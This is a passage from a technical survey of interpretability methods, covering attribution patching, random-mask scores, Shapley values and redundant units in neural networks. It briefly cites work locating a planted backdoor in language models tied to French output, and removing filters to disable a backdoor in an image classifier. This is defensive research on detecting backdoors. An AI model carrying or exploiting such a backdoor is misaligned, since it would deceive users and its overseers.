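Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons that GradDrop helped most on a prompt about cities and countries. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which fits this explanation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt, and GradDrop was less useful when they averaged over many prompts.

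The combination of both remedies is called AtP*. Even without them, attribution patching found the most important units with less computation than any alternative tested, including patching random groups. AtP* was better at finding the few units that attribution patching had ranked far too low.

### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate by adding back the second-order term. If patching changes a unit's activations by δ, the error of attribution patching is

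½ δᵀHδ + Φ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the readout with respect to those activations, and Φ is a smaller remainder if δ is small enough. H can be enormous, but the method needs only the product Hδ, which one can compute with a second backward pass. In their timings, the correction made attribution patching take 2.8 to 2.9 times as long.

For large changes, they divide δ into several steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at each one. In theory, the remaining error falls with the square of the number of steps. This can also help with min(h, 1) at h = 2, where a single correction does nothing. Five equal steps towards zero start at 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The slope is 1 only at the last two, so the estimate is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, much closer to the true effect of 1.

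They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The tasks included choosing the right one of two names and completing a fact:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
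| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well for names in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, the change in activation is so large that a single correction overshoots and doubles the error. For facts, even the five-step version leaves errors above 40%.

Curvature may not be the main cause of these remaining errors. Summing slopes along the path from a to a′ for one head at a time should give that head's exact patching effect if the steps are small enough. On the Pythia name task, however, this method's error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. Either the readout changes too sharply for 35 steps to capture, or the estimates and measured effects differ in some way that Zhang and Wang don't explain.

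The errors are smaller for typical components. For zero ablation, the median relative error was 13.2% for GPT-2 on names, 9.4% for Pythia-410M on names and 19.2% for Gemma-2-2B on facts. One correction reduced these to 2.2%, 4.7% and 4.1%. Gradients therefore estimate the effect of zero ablation fairly well for most components, but can be far off for those with the largest effects, which are usually the ones researchers care about.

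Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network's later response, not from the patched component's own nonlinearity. This is plausible for attention heads, but their results for neurons suggest otherwise. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% when they patched neurons just before the activation function and 4.3% just after it. Kramár and colleagues point out that patching at either point has the same effect on the output, so the activation function must cause most of the difference in error.

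Their main evidence against a local explanation is that correcting for the activation function's curvature, using ½f″(z)δ², made the estimates much worse. But this formula leaves out the slope of the readout with respect to the neuron's output, so we wouldn't expect it to work even if the error were entirely local. For neurons, the simplest remedy is to measure the activation after the nonlinear function, where a second-order correction adds little.

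Other methods calculate the slopes differently. Li and Subramani use relevance patching, which multiplies the same difference in activations by a slope from a modified backward pass. The modification changes how gradients pass through the network's nonlinear parts but leaves its outputs unchanged.

Using slopes from several points can make a large difference on some tasks and none on others. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scores methods by how much of a model's performance their top-ranked components preserve. On four tests of grammatical agreement, a method that uses slopes from a single point scored 1.10 to 1.26, and one that averages slopes along a path scored 1.10 to 1.27. On four arithmetic tasks, the single-point method scored 0.14 on all four, while the path method scored 0.91 to 1.20. Good results on one kind of task are therefore weak evidence that a gradient method will work on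 another.

### Costs, screening and confirmation

The table gives the approximate amount of computation needed to score N units on one input, or on one pair of inputs for patching. S is the number of points on a path, and L is the number of layers.

| Method | Computation |
|---|---|
| Removing or patching each unit | N + 1 forward passes |
| Gradient times activation | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
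| Attribution patching | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass |
| AtP* | Attribution patching, plus less than 2 forward passes and up to L backward passes |
| Second-order correction | About 3 times attribution patching |
| Conductance | At least S forward and S backward passes |
| Slopes summed along a separate path for each unit | About S × N forward and backward passes |

The last method can require more computation than direct removal. For the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, ten points per path require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, and Zhang and Wang estimate that one task would take about 25 days on one graphics processor. Patching each head directly would need about a tenth as many forward passes and no backward passes, and would give each head's exact effect.

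Gradients are therefore most useful when there are too many units to remove one at a time. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, measuring the effects directly is usually better. Kramár and colleagues also recommend ordinary patching for whole layers, because there are few of them and replacing one is a large change whose effect a linear approximation may estimate badly.

When there are many small units, the usual approach is to rank them by the absolute value of their gradient scores, remove the top-ranked ones one by one, and report the measured effects. This eliminates false positives with little computation. To look for false negatives, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining units. For each unit, they compare the average effect of subsets that include it with that of subsets that don't, which gives an upper confidence limit on the largest effect they could have missed.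 The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, so it is less reliable when units interact strongly.

Zhang and Wang instead divide the size of the second-order term by the first-order estimate to decide which scores to distrust. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those with errors above 50%. However, only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by its true effect on the name task but 27th by attribution patching. Its ratio was 1.32, above the threshold, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

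Measuring the effects of a few units exactly can also improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many of the errors on a given prompt have the same sign. They patch a small sample of units, including some with low estimates, and shift the estimates for all unmeasured units by the sample's median error. They use their remaining measurements on the units with the highest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using every measurement on the units with the highest estimates.

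They also found that the estimates for a component tend to have similar errors on different prompts for the same task. Corrections learned from a few prompts reduced the error in estimated average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%. They estimate that such a correction saves as much computation as it requires within a few thousand prompts, so it makes sense only for long analyses.

Removing a single neuron often can't confirm its gradient score, even if the score is correct, because most of the effects that Mishra tried to measure were too small to detect. Researchers can instead remove a group of high-scoring neurons and compare the effect with that of removing random groups from the same layers. Removing units one at a time also can't show that gradients have missed duplicated units, because both methods score those units close to zero.

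An intervention meant to confirm a gradient estimate should measure the behavior that the claim is about. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models with a planted backdoor linked to French output. It used gradient times activation to rank features, which are patterns of activation that a separate network extracts. Some features in late layers scored highly because they contributed to the final French words, although changing them didn't control the backdoor. Their scores could be accurate estimates of their effect on those words, but only an intervention that measured whether the backdoor still worked could show whether these features controlled it.

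## Dropping many filters at random

Single-unit removal and gradients both give each unit in EITHER a score of zero, because its partner is always on. Random masks sometimes turn the partner off, and the unit then gets some credit.

### The procedure

The researcher chooses a keep probability q and runs the trained network with many random masks, each of which leaves every unit on with probability q, independently of the others. The score of unit i is then

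s_i(q) = (mean readout with unit i on) − (mean readout with unit i off).

The other units are on equally often in both groups of runs, so on average the difference between the groups comes from unit i. The score is the average effect of switching unit i on, taken over random states of the rest of the network.

Another way to get the scores is a linear regression. Let r_i be 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off. The researcher then fits

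readout ≈ b + w_1·r_1 + w_2·r_2 + … + w_n·r_n

and uses the coefficient w_i as the score of unit i. With enough independent masks, w_i settles at the same value as s_i(q). Regression usually needs fewer masks, because it corrects for the other units that happened to be on.

Regression can need far fewer masks than the difference in means. Suppose 1,000 units each add the same amount w to the readout and don't interact. After N masks, the difference in means has a standard error of about w·√(1000/N), so it takes about 100,000 masks to reduce the error to 10% of w. Regression can recover every effect exactly from 1,001 suitably varied masks. Removing the units one at a time also takes 1,001 runs, so random masks save no computation in this case. They are useful because units in real networks interact.

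### One score for each keep probability

In AVERAGE, switching on h1 adds 0.5 to the output whether h2 is on or off. In EITHER, switching on h1 changes the output only if h2 is off, which has probability 1 − q. In BOTH, it changes the output only if h2 is on, which has probability q. The scores for h2 are the same as for h1:

| Network | Score | q = 1 | q = 0.99 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.5 | Average over all q |
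|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVERAGE | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| EITHER | 1 − q | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| BOTH | q | 1 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As q approaches 1, the scores approach the effects of removing one unit from the intact network. As q approaches 0, they approach the effects of switching on one unit while all the others are off.

The three networks have clearly different scores at q = 0.9 and identical scores at q = 0.5, so a researcher who reports only one score per unit should say which q it came from. Comparing scores at two values of q gives more information. When q falls from 0.99 to 0.9, a unit's score rises tenfold in EITHER, stays the same in AVERAGE and falls slightly in BOTH. This pattern is harder to interpret in a large network, because a lower q also damages everything else that the output depends on.

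### Effects that need several units

A random mask is more likely to break an effect that needs many units than one that needs few. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, work out by how much. They split a network's output into effects of single variables, pairs, triples and so on, where the effect of a group is the part that no smaller group can explain. If an effect needs k units, all k survive a random mask with probability q^k:

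| Units needed | q = 0.99 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 98% | 81% | 25% |
| 4 | 96% | 66% | 6% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 0.1% |

The average size of the effect shrinks by the same factor if the effect is a product, which becomes zero when any of the quantities being multiplied is zero. For other effects, the theorem adds a term for what remains when only some of the units are off.

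The same reasoning gives the score of a single unit. If an output of 1 needs four units, removing any one of them from the intact network lowers the output by 1. Under random masks, switching on one of these units matters only if the other three are on, so its score is q³, which is 0.73 at q = 0.9 and 0.125 at q = 0.5. A ranking at q = 0.5 would put this unit below one that adds 0.2 to the output on its own, although removing this unit from the intact network lowers the output five times as much.

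Lengerich and colleagues demonstrate the bias with networks that they trained to predict the product of k independent on/off variables. Without dropout, the trained networks were confident for every k tested. With dropout, their predictions barely changed for k = 1 but became highly uncertain for k = 4. Lengerich and colleagues therefore advise caution with explanations based on dropout.

The bias also affects training. *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) proves that dropout weakens interactions between units, because patterns that involve more units are less likely to survive a mask. The paper also points out that masks with q = 0.5 choose every subset of units with equal probability, as does the Banzhaf value, a measure of a player's importance in game theory.

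### Averaging over all keep probabilities

Researchers who don't want to choose one q can average over all values of q. The result is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. The usual definition starts with every unit off and switches the units on one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of unit i is the change in the readout when unit i is switched on, averaged over all possible orders.

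With two units there are only two orders. In EITHER, h1 adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. In BOTH, it adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. In AVERAGE, it adds 0.5 either way. The Shapley value of h1 is therefore 0.5 in all three.

*A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) gives the link to random masks, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proved in 1972:

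φ_i = ∫₀¹ s_i(q) dq.

To see why it holds, suppose each unit switches on at an independent random time, uniform between 0 and 1. Every order is then equally likely. If unit i switches on at time q, each other unit is already on with probability q, so the expected change is s_i(q). Because q is uniform between 0 and 1, the average over orders equals the average over q.

The integral is also why Shapley values add up to the whole output. Let A(q) be the average readout at keep probability q. The scores of all units at q add up to the slope of A at q. In BOTH, for example, A(q) is q², so its slope is 2q, and each of the two units scores q. Integrating the slope from q = 0 to q = 1 gives A(1) − A(0), the difference between the intact network and the network with every unit off. Conductance adds up for a similar reason, but it follows a path through inputs rather than masks.

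The networks' scores differ at q = 0.9, but averaging over all q hides that difference. If a unit has a Shapley value of 0.5, removing it could do nothing, halve the output or eliminate it. Slopes summed from zero have the same ambiguity.

### Four axioms

Ghorbani and Zou (2020) apply the Shapley value to the filters of image classifiers in *Neuron Shapley*. They justify the choice with four requirements, and only the Shapley value meets all four. A filter that never changes performance, whichever other filters are on, must score zero. Two filters that are interchangeable in every subset must have equal scores. If the performance measure is a sum of two measures, each filter's score must be the sum of its scores on the two. The scores of all filters must add up to the performance of the whole network.

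A score at any fixed q satisfies the first three requirements but generally fails the last, because the scores don't add up. At q = 0.9, the two scores sum to 1.8 in BOTH and 0.2 in EITHER. Adding up is clearly desirable when people share out money, but it is less clear why measures of how much a network depends on each filter should add up, since the effects of real removals don't.

There is some evidence that the axioms don't guarantee the most useful ranking. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, ranked the input features of prediction models and measured how much performance fell when they deleted the top-ranked ones. The Shapley ranking did best in only one of the four settings where they could calculate exact Shapley values. This evidence is indirect for filters because they retrained the model for every subset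 of features.

### Estimating the values in a large network

Inception-v3, the larger of the two classifiers that Ghorbani and Zou studied, has 17,216 filters before its final layer. An exact calculation would require testing all 2^17,216 subsets of these filters, so they estimate the values in three steps.

The method first samples random orders in which to remove the filters. For each order, it starts with the intact network and removes filters one by one, replacing each filter's output with its mean over a set of validation images. (The paper calls this "zeroing out", although it uses the mean.) After each removal, the method measures accuracy on a random batch of 128 images. The drop in accuracy is one sample of the removed filter's contribution, and the average over many orders is an unbiased estimate of that filter's Shapley value.

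The second step is truncation, which stops removing filters once accuracy falls below a threshold and records a contribution of zero for every filter still on. The paper gives the threshold for Inception-v3 as 20% in one place and 10% in another. Accuracy usually falls below the threshold after the network loses about a tenth of its filters, so truncation skips more than 90% of the removals in each order.

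The third step concentrates the remaining sampling on uncertain cases. Ghorbani and Zou wanted to find the 100 most important filters, so they didn't need an accurate estimate for every filter. They borrow a technique from multi-armed bandit problems, in which a gambler tries to find the slot machines that pay best without wasting many plays on the others. After each order, the method updates a confidence interval for every filter, and it stops sampling a filter once its interval lies clearly above or below the 100th-largest estimate.

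On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the third step reduced the number of samples to 8.7% of what ordinary sampling needed. The rank correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.988, so the estimates lost little accuracy, even for filters far from the cutoff.

### A few critical filters

Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered the accuracy of Inception-v3 on ImageNet from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing the top 30 lowered it to chance. Removing 20 random filters didn't change accuracy. More of the top 100 filters were in early layers than in late ones, so part of the difference may come from the filters' depth. Random sets matched by layer would have been a better control.

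They then looked for filters that matter to a single class, using accuracy on that class as the readout. They did this for four classes, each time excluding the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the 40 remaining filters that contributed most to accuracy on the class greatly reduced that accuracy but left overall accuracy intact, much as removing the bed unit did in AlexNet. One of the critical filters for "dumbbell" responds to people with bare arms, probably because dumbbells and arms often appear in the same photographs.

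In these class tests, Shapley values identified critical filters better than the size of a filter's weights, the size of its activations or the effect of removing it alone. Single removal may have done worse partly because the tests measured accuracy. With only 25 scoring images per class, accuracy could change only in steps of 4 percentage points, and many single removals probably didn't change it at all. With random masks, other filters are missing too, which leaves more images close to the decision boundary, where removing one more filter can change the answer. Measuring logits instead of accuracy would have made the comparison fairer to single removal.

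### The contest with conductance

Ghorbani and Zou also compared their method with conductance, which adds up gradients as the input changes from a baseline to the actual image. They measured ordinary accuracy and also tested two kinds of repair. In one, they removed filters from a SqueezeNet gender classifier that did badly on black women's faces, and measured accuracy on a set of faces balanced by gender and race. In the other, they removed the Inception-v3 filters that an adversarial attack relied on most.

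| Test | Neuron Shapley | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters removed to reduce Inception-v3 to chance | 30 | About 60 |
| Accuracy on "carousel" after removing 10 filters | 20% | 64% |
| Accuracy on "carousel" after removing 20 filters | 8% | 40% |
| Accuracy on balanced faces, 84.9% before repair | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Filters removed to stop the attack | 16 | 20 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images after stopping the attack | 67% | 53.2% |

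Neuron Shapley performed best in every test. On the balanced faces, it also required removing far fewer filters than conductance, which required removing 105, and accuracy on black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%. Removing filters gives limited protection against attacks, because an attacker who knows which filters are gone can design a new attack.

The comparison somewhat favored Neuron Shapley. For overall accuracy, conductance was averaged over only 100 images, while Neuron Shapley drew its batches from 25,000. Neuron Shapley also estimated changes in accuracy, which is what the test measured. Conductance needs a readout with a useful gradient, such as a logit, so it can't target accuracy directly. The "carousel" result is stronger evidence because both methods used the same number of images there.

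The computing times are also less comparable than they look. On 100 machines, Neuron Shapley took 21 hours and conductance took 19, but Ghorbani and Zou calculated conductance separately for each filter, which took about 46 million gradient calculations. One backward pass gives the gradients for all filters at once, so 100 images with 50 points per path need only about 5,000 forward and backward passes. A more efficient implementation could have averaged conductance over many more images in the same time.

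They also trained a second SqueezeNet with filter dropout at q = 0.5. It classified gender with 95.0% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the first network. Its filters' Shapley values were more concentrated around zero, and it could lose almost half of its lowest-scoring filters without much harm. It also withstood the removal of high-scoring filters better, which they attribute to extra redundancy, but removing the top 30 filters could still destroy its performance.

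### A regression model of the whole network

Random masks can also supply data for a simplified model of a network. Narendra and colleagues built such a model for three classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 to rank filters by importance. They reduced each feature map to its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values. They fitted a regression for every filter, predicting its norm from the norms of all filters in the previous layer. To include the effects of interventions, they added runs in which they set a random 10% of a layer's filters to zero.

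Together, the regressions form a structural causal model. The paper checked this model by passing images through the regressions from the first layer to the last and measuring how often the final answer was right. The last column below, calculated from the two accuracies, gives the smallest possible share of images on which one of the two is right and the other wrong.

| Network | Network's accuracy | Regression model's accuracy | Minimum disagreement |
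|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.910 | 0.902 | 0.8% |
| ResNet32 | 0.924 | 0.727 | 19.7% |
| LeNet5 | 0.706 | 0.830 | 12.4% |

They consider these results satisfactory. However, the regression model gets many images wrong that ResNet32 gets right, and many right that LeNet5 gets wrong. The mismatch with LeNet5 is just as much of a problem, because a faithful copy would reproduce LeNet5's mistakes and so also have an accuracy of about 0.706. The regression model must be using the information in the image differently from the network, and removing a filter may affect it differently too.

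The paper doesn't explain how the simplified model beat the original. One possibility is that the regressions were fitted and scored on the same images, since the paper describes a single dataset for both steps.

The close match for VGG19 is better evidence, but still weak. The network is wrong on 9.0% of images and the model on 9.8%. If they get different images wrong, they disagree on 18.8% of the data. Measuring how often their answers agree, including on images the network gets wrong, would have settled how closely they match.

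Checking only part of a model can be misleading. In an earlier version of their model, Narendra and colleagues reduced each feature map to one bit, according to whether its norm was unusually high. The best regressions predicted these bits with an average accuracy of 98.7%, but the complete chain classified images worse than random guessing. Small errors can accumulate over many layers, and a single bit may leave out most of the information the later layers use.

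To rank the filters of VGG19, they set each filter's norm to zero in the regression model and recorded the fall in the model's accuracy. They never compared this ranking with the effects of removing the same filters from VGG19 itself, which would have been easy because zeroing a filter needs no retraining and no layer of VGG19 has more than 512 filters. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the regression model's ranking also applies to VGG19.

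### Testing scores on new masks

Comparison with real removals is central to COAR, the method Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) present in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. For each input, they remove random sets of components, record the gap between the correct answer's logit and the highest wrong one, and fit a linear regression that predicts this gap from which components were removed. They then remove new random sets and correlate the measured gaps with the sums of the fitted scores.

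In image classifiers built from convolutional layers, the components are filters, which they remove by setting their weights to zero. In GPT-2 they are single rows of the weight matrices, and in the language model Phi-2 they are blocks of ten rows. With the same share of components removed in fitting and testing, the average correlations were:

| Model and data | Components | Masks per input | Share removed | Correlation |
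|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 10% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 | 100,000 | 5% | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 | 200,000 | 2.5% | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes/no questions | 55,552 | 100,000 | 2.5% | 0.66 |

A correlation of 0.65 means the scores account for about 42% of the variation between masks. The rest comes from interactions, which a sum of separate scores can't represent, and from errors in the scores. For ResNet-50, adding up the effects of removing each filter alone gave a correlation of only 0.34, which accounts for about 12%. Conductance and internal influence also did poorly.

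This test favours COAR because it uses random sets of the same size as those used to fit the scores. It shows that single-removal effects poorly predict what happens when a twentieth of the filters are missing, but not that COAR better estimates what one filter does in the intact network, since single removal measures that exactly by definition.

Shah and colleagues confirm that the scores depend on the share of filters removed. They fitted two sets of scores for ResNet-50, one with 5% removed and one with 10%. The first set better predicted the effects of small removals, and the second better predicted those of large ones. We would expect this from the toy networks, where the score changes with q whenever units interact.

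The level of their scores is also somewhat arbitrary, because every mask in an experiment removes the same number of components. If we add a constant to every coefficient and lower b to compensate, none of the predictions for these masks change. The data therefore determine only the differences between scores, and the sign of each score must depend on some other feature of the fitting procedure. Masks that switch each unit independently don't have this problem, because the number of units removed varies.

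Shah and colleagues tested the scores separately by removing small sets of selected filters. They chose eight of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters by comparing the filters' scores on images of chain-link fences with their scores on other images. Removing the eight lowered accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy unchanged. They also tested a ResNet-18 with a planted backdoor that linked a blue square to the class "aeroplane". Adding the square to test images lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%. Removing 25 filters raised accuracy on images with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on images without it by no more than 1%.

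### Networks that barely work

The main objection to random masks is that a network missing many units hardly functions, so a unit's effect there may have little to do with its role in the intact network. Some of the best evidence comes from Ghorbani and Zou, who found that in 100 random removal sequences, Inception-v3 stopped working after losing about 10% of its filters, and SqueezeNet after losing about 20%. The Shapley value weights every q from 0 to 1 equally, so roughly nine tenths of the weight for Inception-v3 goes to networks that no longer classify images.

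Dropping many filters at random distorts the scores less than it seems to when the readout is accuracy. Once a network is guessing at random, removing another filter can't lower its accuracy much, so such networks add almost nothing to any filter's score. Nearly all of a filter's Shapley value comes from networks with more than 90% of their filters on, which also justifies truncation.

But the method then loses much of its advantage in finding duplicated units. Suppose AVERAGE, EITHER and BOTH are each part of a large network that gives no useful output below q = 0.9. Only values of q from 0.9 to 1 contribute to the integral, which gives each unit a score of 0.05 in AVERAGE, 0.005 in EITHER and 0.095 in BOTH. A unit in EITHER scores one nineteenth as much as a unit in BOTH, so units with a duplicate again look unimportant. The scores all equal 0.5 only if the rest of the network keeps working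 at every q.

The objection is stronger when the readout is a logit. A broken network still produces logits, and they keep changing as more units are dropped. An average over all q would give these changes full weight, although they may reflect activations that no image could produce. Shah and colleagues similarly stress that ablation systematically shifts activations outside their normal distribution rather than truly removing a component. They present their scores as predictions of how the output responds to that shift.

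Networks trained with filter dropout are an exception, because training prepares their later layers for missing filters. Ghorbani and Zou note that standard convolutional networks usually don't use dropout in their convolutional layers, so this exception covers few of the classifiers that people want to explain.

The best reply to the objection is to remove only the highest-scoring filters from the intact network. Removing the top ten of Inception-v3's 17,216 filters left 99.94% of them on, but accuracy still fell by almost half. Those ten filters together therefore matter to the network as it normally runs, however their scores were obtained. The low scores can't be confirmed this way, because nobody can test every small group of low-scoring filters.

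For questions about the intact network, it therefore seems best to keep q high enough that the network performs almost normally, and to report its average performance under the masks alongside the scores. Lower values of q better suit studies of how a network functions when damaged.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, estimated Shapley values for the experts in Mixtral 8x7B, a large language model. An expert is a sub-network. The model has 32 layers with eight experts each, and it uses only two of the eight in each layer for any one token. The researchers scored all 256 experts on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities, using 1,000 random orderings of the experts. This took just under nine days on one graphics processor.

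Removing one expert in an early layer lowered average accuracy on these tasks by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer made no significant difference. The arithmetic scores also predicted which experts mattered on a harder task, the school maths problems of GSM8K, where the model's accuracy was about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy by only 14%, but removing the 40 highest-scoring ones reduced it to zero.

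Dixit and colleagues also applied the method to small networks that classify handwritten digits. In networks with just enough neurons for the task, a neuron's average weight had almost no correlation with its Shapley value when training did not penalize large weights, but a high correlation when it did. Mozer and Smolensky's warning about weights therefore applies much more to some networks than others.

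Other researchers use the scores to decide which filters to protect when a network learns several tasks in turn, because it tends to lose accuracy on earlier ones. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang, 2026) estimates Shapley values after each task, using the same mean replacement, truncation and bandit step as Neuron Shapley, and freezes the weights of the highest-scoring filters. With ImageNet's classes split into ten tasks, a ResNet-18 trained this way reached 41.3% accuracy, compared with 40.15% for a competing method that stores 20,000 old images. The comparison is between complete training methods, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the Shapley values.

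Some scores called Shapley values are calculated without switching units off. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) ranks attention heads for pruning by a "Shapley value" calculated from how varied their attention patterns are, alone and in pairs, and removes heads only after ranking them. This score measures how much information the patterns contain, but a head can have highly varied patterns without affecting the model's answer.

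*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) also starts from attention patterns, but tests its ranking of heads on the language model itself. It trains a separate classifier to predict from the patterns whether the model's output is correct, and uses Shapley-based scores to find the heads this classifier relies on. It then zeroes up to 800 of those heads in the language model and compares how much the predictions change with how much they change when the same number of random heads are zeroed. Narendra and colleagues could have tested their filter ranking in the same way.

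Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that scores for individual units can't reveal whether two units have overlapping functions, and suggest studying pairs. The interaction measure that Zhang and colleagues use would distinguish the toy networks. With all other units held fixed, it is

f(both on) − f(only h1 on) − f(only h2 on) + f(both off).

This equals 0 in AVERAGE, −1 in EITHER and +1 in BOTH. A negative value means that each unit adds less when the other is on, as duplicates do, and a positive value means that each adds more.

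Scoring pairs of filters is difficult because there are so many, about 148 million in Inception-v3. The masks used to score single filters also provide a little data on every pair. If each filter is off in 5% of 100,000 masks, a given pair is off together in only about 250 of them.

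## When several units do the same job

Removing one unit from EITHER leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that an effect has two or more causes, each sufficient on its own. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so the breakage doesn't depend on either throw alone. But it would be strange to conclude that neither rock broke the bottle.

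### Mueller's argument

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that researchers who study networks by intervention miss some causes. They count a unit as a cause if changing it changes the output, but when several units are each sufficient for the output, removing only one doesn't change it. If networks often contain such units, a search that changes one unit at a time will miss some of them, and nobody knows how many or of what kind.

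The weakest premise is that networks often contain such causes. Mueller supports it by noting that people can prune trained networks, or train smaller ones to imitate them, with little loss of performance. But pruning may be harmless because the removed parts did nothing, and successful imitation shows only that the original was larger than necessary. Mueller accepts that, as of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, as in AVERAGE, so removing any one component has a measurable effect.

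The six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words starting with a vowel after "an" are a closer example. Removing all six made a large difference, but removing any one of them made almost none. However, these neurons are spread over several layers, so the later ones might be responding to the loss of an earlier one. Mueller treats such cases separately, as preemption, where Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's matters only if hers misses.

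Because activations are continuous, even a duplicated unit should have some small effect, but Mueller notes that researchers usually keep only the units whose effects exceed some threshold. Suppose a later neuron responds along an S-shaped curve, with an activation of 0.05 when two units are off, 0.953 when one is on and 1.000 when both are on. Removing both units lowers the activation by 0.95, but removing either one alone lowers it by only about 0.05, so a threshold of 0.1 would exclude both.

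Mueller gives a reason not to accept missing a few causes, even when there are so many units to search. Networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. The missing causes would then not be a random sample, and the resulting picture of the network would be biased.

### Chains of causes

Mueller also argues that one event can depend on a second, and the second on a third, without the first depending on the third. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

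A network can easily have this structure. Suppose unit a has an activation of 1, unit b copies a, and the output is 1 − a + b. Removing b lowers the output from 1 to 0. Removing a also sets b to 0, but the output stays at 1 because a's direct effect of −1 and its effect of +1 through b both disappear.

Computer scientist Joseph Halpern has shown that dependence carries over if a can set b to any value b can take and every path from a to the output goes through b. Mueller doubts that single neurons or attention heads often meet these conditions. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer lies on every path, but it contains too much information to interpret easily.

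This matters for learning how a network builds up an intermediate result. In Pythia-70M, earlier researchers had found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item of a sequence, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on the model's output. He found features in the first layer that respond to particular numbers, then features for lists of numbers, then features for increasing sequences. He also found less useful features, such as one for numbers inside citations, so measuring every local effect would soon make the explanation unmanageably long.

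### Testing the proposed remedies

Mueller recommends switching units on as well as off, as Heimersheim and Nanda do to find OR circuits. A researcher who counts a unit as a cause if it passes either test would find all four units in EITHER and BOTH.

The combination can still fail, for example in a network with three units whose output is 1 if at least two of them are on. Removing one unit from the intact network doesn't change the output, and neither does switching one on when all three are off. To detect these units, a researcher must change two at once or use random masks. Random masks with a keep probability of 0.5 give each unit a score of 0.5.

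Mueller also suggests a greedy search, which removes the unit with the largest effect, then the unit with the largest effect after that removal, and so on. This works if the duplicates are imperfect, but if they are exact, h1 scores zero at the first step, like every irrelevant unit, and the search finds the pair only by luck.

More varied data help distinguish units that have different functions but happen to agree on a narrow dataset. Mueller gives the example of one unit that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help to predict country names. Texts with only one kind of term would separate them. Varied data can't separate exact copies, because they respond identically to every input.

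### The pair interaction

Researchers can also calculate the interaction between two units from ablation effects, as the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

I_12 = Δ_12 − Δ_1 − Δ_2.

This reverses the signs of Zhang and colleagues' measure, giving +1 in EITHER, −1 in BOTH and 0 in AVERAGE. A positive value now means that removing both units together does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

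Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for pairs of units that do the same job in a small network that reads handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. They removed units from its first hidden layer of 20. Removing some pairs did more harm than the two separate removals added together, and the excess was largest for units 4 and 16. For one pair, the network misread more than half of the sixes only when both units were missing. Removing units 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on fives by 5.16 points, which is more than the sum of the gains from removing each alone (3.14 and 0.45). Meyes and colleagues take the extra harm as a sign of redundancy. They illustrate it with only a few of the 190 possible pairs, so it is unclear how typical these are.

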